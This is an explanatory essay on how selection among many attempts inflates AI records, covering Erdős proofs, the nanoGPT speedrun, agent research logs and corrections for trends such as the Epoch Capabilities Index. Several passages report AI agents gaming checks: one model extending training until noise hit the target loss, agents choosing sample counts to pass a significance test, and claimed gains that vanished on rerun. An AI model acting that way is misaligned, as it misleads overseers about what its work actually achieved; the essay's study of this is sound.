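Open problems have no answer key, and many AI solutions to them are proofs that a computer program has verified line by line. In one of the best-known examples, Live Science (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

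Luck can inflate a benchmark score, but a correct proof stays correct when rechecked, whether the model found it on the first try or the ten-thousandth. An error in the formal statement can still go unnoticed, because the program checks only that the proof matches the statement it received. People have to make sure that the statement expresses the original question.

A proof shows that the system can solve the problem at least once, but not how likely it was to succeed or what a similar success would cost. A laboratory that tries ten famous problems with equal effort and solves one can make the same announcement as a laboratory that tries only one and solves it. Even a full count of attempts leaves much uncertainty when successes are rare. For one success in ten independent tries, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

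Agents that divide up the work make one attempt together, so the number of agents isn't the number of attempts. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, they used about 100 years of agent time. To estimate a success rate, we would need to know how many similar efforts failed, on this problem and on others. It would also help to know how much of the solution came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

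In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao on the problem that "successes are announced and failures are not." They call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and their own benchmark supplies the denominator by counting failures too.

### Success rates on Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of mathematical problems, and Thomas Bloom maintains a website that catalogues them. Many are obscure, and some turned out to be easy once anyone looked at them, so a success rate over all of them would be hard to interpret. An earlier proof-searching agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. But some statements were parts or variants of a problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems that the agent unambiguously settled.

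For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult problems from the 652 that were still open. A system must write a proof or a disproof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 working hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

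The budget affected even this small count. GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1, a 1931 question about sets of whole numbers, but Epoch AI did not count the result because the attempt cost $405, which was over the limit. The attempt ran over because Epoch AI had tracked spending at an older model's lower prices.

Epoch AI then gave the same model more attempts at most of the problems, usually with larger budgets and with variations in the agent set-up. The table includes the benchmark run.

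| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Of the five problems the model solved, it could solve two reliably. In a first look at the six disproofs of problem 74, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments. A single announcement would poorly describe the model's success on problems 548 and 571, each of which it solved in one of three attempts. Those one-in-three rates are probably too high, because a problem the model solves one time in ten would give the same result about a quarter of the time.

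Adding up the success rates suggests that in one pass over all 68 problems at these larger budgets, the model would solve about three on average, compared with the five it solved at least once. The relative gap is about as wide as the one between GPT-5's single-run score and its pass@32 on FrontierMath, although GPT-6 Astra completed at most six attempts at any one problem. It might solve several of the 56 other problems with a few dozen more attempts.

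All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The cheapest successful attempts on the five problems cost $1,586 in total, so counting only those attempts would underestimate the cost of the results by a factor of more than 100. The benchmark run, which had a smaller budget and tried every problem once, cost about $10,000 per problem solved.

These rates may understate the model's mathematical ability, because they count only proofs that it could write in Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another famous Erdős problem, the proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. A model could find a correct argument within the $300 budget but run out of money while formalising it.

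A few failed attempts are also weak evidence about whether a problem will soon be solved. By 29 October 2026, two months after the launch, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had failed on 12 of those 17 in Epoch AI's attempts. OpenAI solved many of the problems at once in October, when it released more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately, and its success rates cover only its own attempts.

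The number of uncounted attempts is probably growing fast. The share of new maths preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. More attempts would produce more solved problems even if the models had not improved. Epoch AI's benchmark run avoids this bias because every model gets the same 68 problems and the same budget, and failures count too.

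## What do records look like when the attempts are counted?

Epoch AI could count the failures on Erdős problems because it made all the attempts itself. Public contests seldom have such a count, but some entrants have published one for the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 processors and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token and is measured in nats. At 3.28 nats, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 3.8%.

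METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the contest's history in April 2026. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR attributes a 21-fold speedup to fairly simple changes, such as switching to a newly released software library, and the remaining factor of about 1.5 to deeper ideas.

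METR warns that the record list leaves out the failures of both people and AI agents. Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent and a person together, and METR could not tell how many failed tries came before them, how much computing they took, or how closely people directed the agents.

Some contributors have described their failures. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made training worse. One idea cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. In interviews METR (2026) published in July, two contributors who had set 25 records between them said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One record came from the only idea that worked out of about 30, and another took about two attempts. At those rates, the 82 records up to April 2026 would have taken between about 160 and 2,500 ideas.

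Even that range covers only people who eventually succeeded. Ten of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the speedup, which METR takes as some reassurance that no large group was trying without success. This reassurance is weak because the list leaves out anyone who never set a record.

### How the contest guards against lucky runs

Two training runs of the same code end with slightly different losses, so an entrant could run a version many times and submit the luckiest run, even if the version's average loss missed the target. The contest's rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) prevent this by requiring a mean loss of at most 3.28. Entrants must submit enough runs to show this at p < 0.01, so a version whose true mean loss was exactly 3.28 would pass less than 1% of the time.

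With *n* runs that have mean loss *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual test statistic is

$$t = \frac{3.28 - m}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

For ten runs, *t* must be above 2.82 to pass. The students' version had a mean loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105 over ten runs, which gives *t* = 4.07 and p ≈ 0.0014, so it passed.

The students also ran the previous record's code ten times. Its mean loss was 3.27941 with a standard deviation of 0.00145, which gives *t* = 1.29 and a p-value of roughly 0.1, so the record would have failed the contest's own test on this retest. The original submission may have been lucky, or the hardware may have made a difference, since the students used H200 processors for this comparison.

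The rules waive the test for changes that only make the software run faster and shouldn't affect what the model learns. That exception let in some records that missed the target loss of 3.28. A contributor later found that records 23 and 24 had a mean loss of about 3.281, and records 22 and 25 probably did too. Jordan, who runs the contest, left all four in place. The cause was probably a change Jordan made to the number format while retiming an earlier record. Record 26 brought the loss back below 3.28.

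### A 1% threshold after thousands of tries

A threshold of 0.01 limits the risk for one version chosen in advance. Suppose instead that an entrant tests many useless variants, each with a true mean loss of exactly 3.28, and submits any that pass.

| Useless variants tested | Expected number that pass | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
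| 650 | 6.5 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically 100% |

The entrant can bring the overall risk back to 1% by dividing the threshold by the number of variants. For 10,000 variants the threshold becomes one in a million, so the mean loss must be 4.75 standard errors below the target instead of 2.33. Establishing the same margin then takes about four times as many runs.

A protection that takes less compute is to screen each variant with one run and test those that pass on new runs. Only the variants tested on new runs then add to the risk of a false pass. The students did this, and about a third of their ideas failed after a single run, while most of the others got eight runs. If 16 useless variants had reached the new runs, the chance of at least one passing by luck would have been 15%.

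The size of a false gain matters as much as its probability. When the students cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps, they saved 1.6 seconds and the loss rose by 0.0038 nats, so each 0.001 nats of loss is equivalent to about 0.4 seconds. A mean of eight runs has a standard error of about 0.0005 nats. The best of 1,000 equally good variants would look 3.24 standard errors better than it is, which is 0.0016 nats, or about 0.7 seconds.

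Luck on that scale could produce an improvement as small as the students' 0.6 seconds. It is a poor explanation for the June 2026 record, in which an AI system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to Wang (2026), and it could explain almost none of the fall from 45 minutes. As on SWE-bench Verified, luck doesn't add up from one record to the next, because each entrant has to reach 3.28 in new runs.

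OpenAI required a minimum margin for new records in Parameter Golf, a contest it modelled on the speedrun. Entrants had ten minutes on eight H100s to train a model with the lowest possible loss, and the model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes. A new record had to improve the loss by at least 0.005 nats, and entrants had to show that improvement at p < 0.01. If runs varied as much as they do in the speedrun, 0.005 nats would be about ten standard errors of an eight-run mean, and nobody could realistically try enough useless variants for one to pass by luck. The drawback is that many small real improvements don't count, such as the students' 30-step cut, which saved less than 0.005 nats' worth of training.

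OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks, and that it also reran every entry on the record leaderboard. Most entrants used coding agents, and many submissions were small changes to the leading entries at the time. When an entry that broke the rules scored well, other agents sometimes copied it and developed its approach further. A significance test can't catch that problem, because a score that comes from breaking the rules can be repeated in new runs.

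### Rerunning the gains that agents report

METR's July study measured how much of an agent's apparent progress on the speedrun remains after a retest. Six models started from record 78, with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and most of the money went to experiments. The agents could score their own versions as often as they liked. METR told them to explore with a few runs and confirm promising versions with eight. It then did at least 40 reruns of every version that an agent claimed as progress.

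All six models improved on the starting point by their own scores. In the reruns, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no improvement, while GPT-5.5 improved by about 1% (0.9 seconds) and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5% (1.3 seconds). METR estimates that these gains equal one or two human contributions.

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed what the two stronger models had found and called it "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's confirmed gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

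One of the rejected changes, by Opus 4.8, has the same problem as lucky runs, but within a single run. The program continued training past its planned end and stopped as soon as the loss reached 3.28. Each extra check gave a small fluctuation another chance to reach the target. METR treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal goal without doing what its designers wanted.

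### Ten thousand runs in one archive

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and builds tools for training AI agents, has published the most complete logs. It has a commercial interest in showing that agents can do research, though anyone can check the data. Its experiments used the speedrun's optimiser track. An optimiser is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Entrants may change the optimiser, the training schedule, the starting weights and a few settings, but not the model or the data. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach a loss of 3.28, so lower is better.

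In May 2026, Prime Intellect ran two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on the nanogpt speedrun for two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). They made about 10,000 training runs, which took some 14,000 processor hours. Claude reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* contains 10,428 of the runs and leaves out 57 that lack a configuration file. The table shows the run counts next to the best result of each wave.

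| Wave | Claude's runs | Claude's best (steps) | Codex's runs | Codex's best (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | 3,100 | 2,165 | 3,205 |
| New ideas only | 81 | No improvement | 254 | No improvement |
| Second | 459 | 3,040 | 2,729 | 3,037 |
| Third | 1,059 | 2,930 | 3,076 | 2,950 |

Codex made 8,224 runs and Claude 2,204, yet Claude finished slightly ahead, so the number of runs explains little of the difference between them. It is also a crude count of attempts, because some runs repeated the same recipe to average out noise and Codex often stopped runs before the schedule had finished. A record on this track may rest on many runs of one recipe. For example, Claude's result of 2,950 steps, shortly before its final record, was the average of 31 runs.

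In the wave without progress, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, not a known method or a change of settings. Neither agent had improved on its starting point after 335 runs. In the other waves, the agents could read other people's submissions to the contest, and both final recipes combine methods that people had recently published there. Claude picked up Contra-Muon, one of the most useful of these methods, only because Claude had stopped working and a restart made it fetch the latest submissions. Prime Intellect concludes that the agents needed new human records to keep improving.

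People also stepped in about 100 times, usually to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or move an agent off a method. The 2,930-step result therefore comes from a search by agents on top of a public search by people, and the archive contains only the agents' runs.

The logs also contain signs of the overrated changes that Hu and Tang found in self-rewriting loops. The agents tended to add components and seldom tried removing any. Prime Intellect had Claude test its final recipe with individual components removed and some settings retuned. This improved the record by about 20 steps, because some components had been hurting performance.

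### How the budget changes the ranking

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes how Prime Intellect repeated the experiment in August with 18 models and 153 runs. This time the agents had no internet access. Each run had eight H200 processors and lasted up to almost nine days.

The company also tightened the noise rule, because agents in earlier runs had exploited the statistical test by choosing how many samples to take. An agent now had to train its recipe eight times on fixed seeds, and a program it couldn't edit accepted the claim only if the mean loss was below 3.27859. That number comes from a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs:

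$$3.28 - \frac{0.004}{\sqrt{8}} \approx 3.27859$$

Under the stricter rule, a recipe whose true loss is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand claims. The baseline recipe, which the contest had accepted at 3,250 steps, needed 3,290 to pass. A 40-step difference between two recipes from different experiments may therefore come entirely from the difference in rules.

The rule is strict, but a long search can still get a useless recipe past it. The longest run made 811 experiments. If each had been a claim for a useless recipe, there would have been a 56% chance of at least one passing. The actual risk was much lower because most experiments were low-compute screening runs, not claims. A separate weakness is that every claim uses the same eight seeds, so a recipe that happens to suit them keeps that advantage in later claims.

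Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives each model's best record and its record after 24 hours. The table shows the top eight entries. Kimi K3 appears twice because Prime Intellect tested it with two agent tools.

| Model and agent tool | Steps after 24 hours | Final record | Days run | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 811 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 292 |
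| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | Not given |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 713 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 963 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, Codex | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 | 509 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 213 |

After 24 hours, Kimi K3 with Prime Agent was 25 steps behind GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, but it finished 128 steps ahead. Kimi K3 gained 195 steps after the first day, while Sol Pro gained 42. Both final runs lasted about three and a half days, so a large difference in running time doesn't explain the change in order. If the benchmark had stopped after a day, Sol Pro would have ranked third, and Opus 4.8, which finished fifth, would have ranked tenth.

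Each model did better with more experiments, but the number of experiments doesn't explain how the models ranked. GPT-5.6 Sol ran 963 experiments in six days and finished 122 steps behind Opus 5, which ran 292 in three days. Prime Intellect also compared the models' best runs at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of generated text. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons.

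How the models handled noisy results seems to matter more. Weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after one bad run, or took their own programming errors as proof that an idea didn't work. Stronger models reran borderline results on three seeds, and after each new record they checked whether older components still helped. The instructions slightly overestimated the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent made its own measurement of the noise, and most of those runs were near the top of the table.

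### What such logs can settle

The table reports only the best run of each model and set-up. The company usually started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. Two runs of the same model with the same tool typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, which implies a standard deviation of about 48. The best of three would then be about 40 steps better than the average run, so someone who started the same model once should expect a result about that much worse after a day. The eight-run test still makes it likely that the recipe itself is good.

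Gaps of that size between models are therefore hard to interpret, including the 25 steps between Kimi K3 and Sol Pro after 24 hours. The final gap of 128 steps is more convincing, though nobody has measured how much runs differ after three and a half days. Kimi K3's better result came with Prime Agent, the company's own tool. Its result with Kimi Code was 44 steps worse, which could be due to the tool or to chance.

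Unlike a list of records, the logs show how many runs went into a record, whether new runs confirmed it and what the search cost. Anyone can also use them to recount the failures. Other contests could keep such logs with little effort. *Leaderboard*, the results page of a workspace where AI agents work on the same track, includes instructions to add results that set no record, so that the page lists everything anyone has tried.

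The data can't show whether the gains would carry over to much larger models, and Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that they would. The data also can't show how agents compare with people. By August the best human result was a submission at 2,600 steps that the contest had not yet accepted, and Fable 5's 2,726 steps closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and that result. Fable 5 ran 811 experiments, but there is no count of the human attempts, so we can't tell which search made better use of its attempts.

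## How can a trend in records be corrected for the number of attempts?

Few benchmarks have logs as complete as those from the nanoGPT speedrun, so correcting a trend usually starts with an estimate of how many attempts went into each record. The whole correction takes five steps:

1. Estimate the number of attempts in each period, with a low and a high figure for the hidden ones.
2. Predict how far the record would have risen if attempts had grown and ability had stayed the same.
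3. Compare the prediction with the observed record.
4. Recompute the trend as if every period had the same number of attempts.
5. Retest the winners on fresh tasks.

The estimate in step 1 can be rough. If scores follow a bell curve, mistaking 1,000 attempts for 100 changes the expected best by only 0.73 standard deviations. Growth in the count matters more than its level. If there are nine unpublished attempts for every published score each year, they raise each year's record by a similar amount and barely affect the trend. The trend changes a lot if developers publish every attempt one year and only one in ten the next.

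### A worked example

Suppose developers make 10 attempts on a benchmark of 500 tasks in its first year and 100 attempts in its second. The best score rises from 60% to 72%. In each year, the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. Noise on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which leaves √(5² − 2.2²), or 4.5 points, for real differences between versions.

On average, the best of 10 attempts is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. With unchanged ability and a standard deviation of 5 points, going from 10 to 100 attempts would raise the best score by 0.97 × 5 = 4.8 points, from 60% to 64.8%. The observed score is 72%, so 7.2 points of the 12-point gain remain after correcting for the number of attempts.

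Step 4 also gives a rise of 7.2 points. Working back from the best scores gives an average score per attempt of about 52.3% in the first year and 59.5% in the second. Ten attempts of the second year's quality would have an expected best score of 67.2%, so with the count fixed at ten, the record rises from 60% to 67.2%. The two methods agree here only because the spread of scores is the same in both years. If the spread changes, step 4 is more reliable because it uses the second year's own scores.

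The formulas for luck and variant spread then divide the 4.8 points that came from extra attempts:

| Source of the rise | Points | After a fresh retest | If attempts stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| More luck, from picking among more scores | 0.9 | Disappears | Adds nothing more |
| Better versions, from picking among more of them | 3.9 | Remains | Adds nothing more |
| Better typical attempts | 7.2 | Remains | Can continue |

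On fresh tasks, the two winners would score about 58.5% and 69.6% on average, a rise of 11.1 points. A retest on 500 new tasks would confirm most of that rise, but it could not measure the 0.9 points due to luck, because each retest score would have a standard error of about 2 points.

Hidden attempts widen the range. If each second-year score was the best of ten tries and each first-year score came from a single try, the number of attempts rose from 10 to 1,000. Assuming the same spread, the extra attempts would account for 8.5 points and leave 3.5. If every score in both years was the best of ten tries, the number rose from 100 to 1,000, and 8.3 points remain. For this benchmark, somewhere between 3.5 and 8.3 of the 12 points therefore came from better typical attempts.

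### Curves of the expected best

Real scores seldom follow a neat bell curve, so step 4 needs a way to work out the best of ten directly from a hundred recorded scores. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed one for language research, where teams train a model many times with different hyperparameters. These are settings that people choose before training, such as how large each update to the model should be. Sort the *B* recorded scores from the lowest, *v*₁, to the highest, *v_B*. The expected best of *n* attempts is then

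$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \left[ \left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n \right]$$

The bracket is the probability that *v_i* is the highest of *n* scores drawn at random, with replacement, from the recorded ones. Plotting the result for every *n* from 1 to *B* gives a curve that starts at the average score and rises towards the highest.

The method that looks better often changes along the curve. Dodge and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier 50 times each to sort film reviews into five grades of sentiment. With fewer than about 10 attempts, a simple logistic regression had the higher expected best score, and with more, a neural network did. In another comparison, the best of three ways to represent words depended on the computing time. One led below two hours, another between about six hours and a day, and the third at ten days. Readers of a paper that reports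 only the highest score would see one winner but not the budget at which it wins. Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 papers picked at random from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything on the team's list of recommended details.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent draws, as in a random search over settings. Developers who learn from each result violate this assumption, because their later attempts are usually better than their earlier ones. Dodge and colleagues also make no claims about budgets larger than the number of attempts made. It is therefore safer to estimate the busier year's record at the quieter year's number of attempts than to do the reverse. Extending a year of 10 attempts to 100 requires a guess about the upper tail of the score distribution, because ten scores are too few to show it.

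### A biased formula that often works better

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula is too low on average for any *n* above 1. Because it puts scores back after each draw, the same score can come up twice, and the highest can be missed. They offered an unbiased formula that draws without putting scores back:

$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_i$$

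The table applies both formulas to five invented scores: 60, 62, 64, 66 and 70.

| Attempts (*n*) | Original formula | Unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| 3 | 67.4 | 68.2 |
| 4 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| 5 | 68.5 | 70.0 |

The bias can reverse a comparison. In one simulation by Tang and colleagues with 25 recorded scores, the original formula ranked a simple network above a more complex one for *n* from 20 to 25, although the complex one was better at those budgets. They also found that bootstrap confidence intervals around the expected best are too narrow. With 50 recorded scores, 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by *n* = 20.

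A year later, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted the proof but still recommended the original formula. In simulations with 30 recorded scores, the unbiased version varied more from sample to sample and had a larger average squared error. They then ran 100 real training runs for each of two classifiers. In samples of 15 to 30 of these runs, the unbiased formula picked the wrong classifier more often than the original did.

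The last row of the table shows why. When *n* equals *B*, the unbiased formula returns the highest score, so the method that did worse was the usual practice of comparing two records. The better method pulls each record down a little towards the scores below it.

The choice between the formulas rarely matters for correcting a trend. Dodge and colleagues found that the curves look very similar with 100 recorded scores, and the bias is smallest when *n* is small compared with *B*, as when cutting a year of 100 attempts down to 10.

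### Subtracting the best of N worthless strategies

Finance has the same problem in a purer form, because a computer can test millions of trading rules on past prices. Analysts rate a rule by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, asked how good the best of *N* worthless rules will look. If each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best of ten will show an annual ratio of about 1.57 on one year of data. (The paper uses an approximation, and the exact value is 1.54, the expected best of ten.)

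More data reduces the noise, so they used the result to set a minimum length for a test. With five years of prices, they advise trying no more than 45 independent rules, since otherwise the best is "almost guaranteed" to show a ratio of 1 by luck. That wording is too strong, because with 45 worthless rules the expected best ratio is about 1, and the best exceeds 1 about 44% of the time. The advice still holds, as few investors would accept those odds.

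Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, built the same idea into a test for a single published result. It replaces the usual question, whether a rule beats zero, with whether it beats the expected best of *N* worthless ones. If *SR* is the observed ratio per period, *T* the number of returns and *V* the variance of the ratios across all the trials, then

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\, e_N, \qquad \text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left( \frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - g_3\, SR + \frac{g_4 - 1}{4} SR^2}} \right)$$

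Here Φ turns a number of standard errors into a probability. The denominator allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve, with *g*₃ measuring how lopsided they are and *g*₄ how often extreme values occur. A result close to 1 means luck among *N* trials is a poor explanation.

The same subtraction works for a benchmark, where the denominator is the standard error of the score. Suppose a known system scores 70% and a developer tries 20 changes to it. The best scores 74%, and the 20 scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is also the standard error of each score. Without accounting for the other 19 attempts, the gain is two standard errors, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. But the expected best of 20 useless changes is 70 + 1.87 × 2 = 73.74%. The remaining 0.26 points are 0.13 standard errors, which lowers the probability to 55%.

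The count *N* should include only independent trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest using principal component analysis, which reduces many overlapping series to a few independent ones. Later users of the deflated ratio group similar strategies into clusters and count the clusters. Coding agents that share a model could be grouped in the same way.

The method subtracts too much, though, if it is applied to AI without care. The variance *V* comes from the observed results, so it includes real differences between the trials as well as noise. This is reasonable in finance, where the starting assumption is that every rule is worthless. But versions of an AI system often do differ in quality, and the method would then count the gain from finding a better one as luck. In the invented benchmark above, it would remove all 4.8 points, although 3.9 of them remain on a retest. The corrected figure is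 therefore a lower limit for the gain.

Bailey and colleagues also point out that a retest can mislead, because someone who retests one winner after another until one passes is again picking the best of many, and because researchers often already know the reserved data. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who proposed a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of prices, which nobody could have seen. The equivalent for an AI benchmark is a set of tasks written after the developer has finalized the system.

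### Replacing the maximum with something steadier

A trend needs less correction if it doesn't rest on the single best score. One option is to fix the number of attempts by rule. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes a contest among training methods in which each entry gets exactly 20 tuning trials per task. The organisers repeat the search five times, for a total of 100 trials per task. From each search, they pick the trial that reaches a target fastest on validation data and record its time to a separate target on test data. They then take the median of the five times. Every entrant has the same *N*, and one lucky search can't decide the result. The rule also limits the compute needed to enter, but the results don't show what a method would achieve with a larger budget.

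When the organisers can't impose such a rule, readers can follow the median or another fixed quantile of the published scores, such as the score that beats 90% of the others. The expected value of these measures is nearly the same for 100 attempts as for 10.

The choice of group matters more than the choice of quantile. In the contests that Yin and Wang studied, poor solutions remained common even late in the contest, and the average improved only modestly while the record advanced. A median over all entries can therefore reflect how many beginners joined. A quantile among the leading systems, such as the tenth-best model each year, avoids most of this problem if the number of models per year stays about the same.

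### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a record curve

One widely quoted trend comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (41 in June 2026, according to Epoch AI) into one scale of general capability. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and a model scores higher if it does well on harder ones. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

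According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models that didn't reason step by step before answering. The trend is a straight line through the 13 models that had the highest score on the day of their release, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. Because each of these scores was a record, the luck in them affects the trend.

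The noise in a score varies by model. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard error of about 2 points, while o1's standard error is below 1 point. Re-estimation also changes scores. In the version of the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September 2026 data, GPT-5.2 leads by 153.3 to 153.1.

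Those data also allow a count of the models that Epoch AI scored from each year, and a look at the field below the record:

| Year of release | Models scored | Median | Tenth best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 104.4 | 116.8 | 126.2 |
| 2024 | 62 | 122.5 | 130.4 | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 60 | 142.1 | 147.1 | 155.1 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 58 | 152.1 | 157.1 | 162.5 |

The gap between the record and the rest of the field has narrowed, whereas it should have widened if extra attempts at the top were driving the record. From 2024 to 2025 the best score rose by 12.4 points, the tenth best by 16.7 and the median by 19.6, and the gaps narrowed again in 2026. The median exaggerates the narrowing because the earlier lists include many small open-weight models, such as six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, and Epoch AI's choice of models has changed since. The tenth-best score is less affected by this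 and still rose faster than the record.

### How much could extra attempts add to the index?

Luck can explain only a small part of the rise in the record score. The index covers 142 models from o1-mini's release to August 2026. If, unrealistically, all of them were equally good and each score had independent noise of 2 points, the best score would be expected to be 5.3 points above the average. The record actually rose by 25.8 points in 21 months.

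A fairer estimate corrects only for growth in the number of attempts, because luck that raises every year's record equally doesn't change the trend. Releases rose from 60 in 2025 to a rate of about 94 a year in 2026, which raises the expected record by 0.17 standard deviations of the noise. If that standard deviation is 2 points, the increase is about 0.3 points.

Real differences between versions could add more. In both 2025 and 2026, the tenth-best model was 5 points above the median, which fits a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5 points. That spread includes noise and progress during the year, so it is probably too wide for this purpose. With that standard deviation, the rise from 60 to 94 models would add 0.8 points.

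The correction is least certain for hidden attempts, because nobody outside the companies knows how many versions they tried for each release. If the true number of candidates started at 60 and grew tenfold every year, with no change in their quality, the record would rise by about 3.9 points in the first year and 3.2 in the second. Better typical models would then account for at least 10 of the 14 points a year. For more candidates alone to produce all 14 points, their number would have to grow about 60,000-fold in the first year and by far more in the second.

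These limits assume a bell curve. A heavier upper tail would let a search find higher scores, and so would a wider spread among the unpublished versions. A wider spread seems unlikely, because versions of one model from one company should resemble each other more than models from different companies. The change of pace since 2024 is also hard to explain by the number of public models, which stayed between 50 and 62 a year from 2023 to 2025 while the trend more than doubled.

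Luck could distort the newest record most. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, up from 169 for the previous leader. The line fitted to data up to June predicts about 168 for that date, with a 90% range for the next record model of about 164 to 174, so the new score is at the upper edge of that range. Selection luck of one or two points could explain part of the 6-point excess, and re-estimating the scale could explain another point or so. It would take several more records to show that the trend had become steeper.

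### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon grows roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses its logarithm, which grows roughly linearly. Epoch AI also reported that growth in the horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

On a logarithmic scale, noise multiplies a horizon. Suppose that one standard error is a factor of 1.5 and that ten equally good models compete for the record. On average, the best result would be about 1.54 standard errors too high, which would make the horizon look 1.5^1.54, or about 1.9, times as long as it is. If horizons doubled every six months, that inflation would equal about five months of progress. It would be the same every year if the number of contenders stayed constant, so only growth in that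 number could make the trend line steeper.

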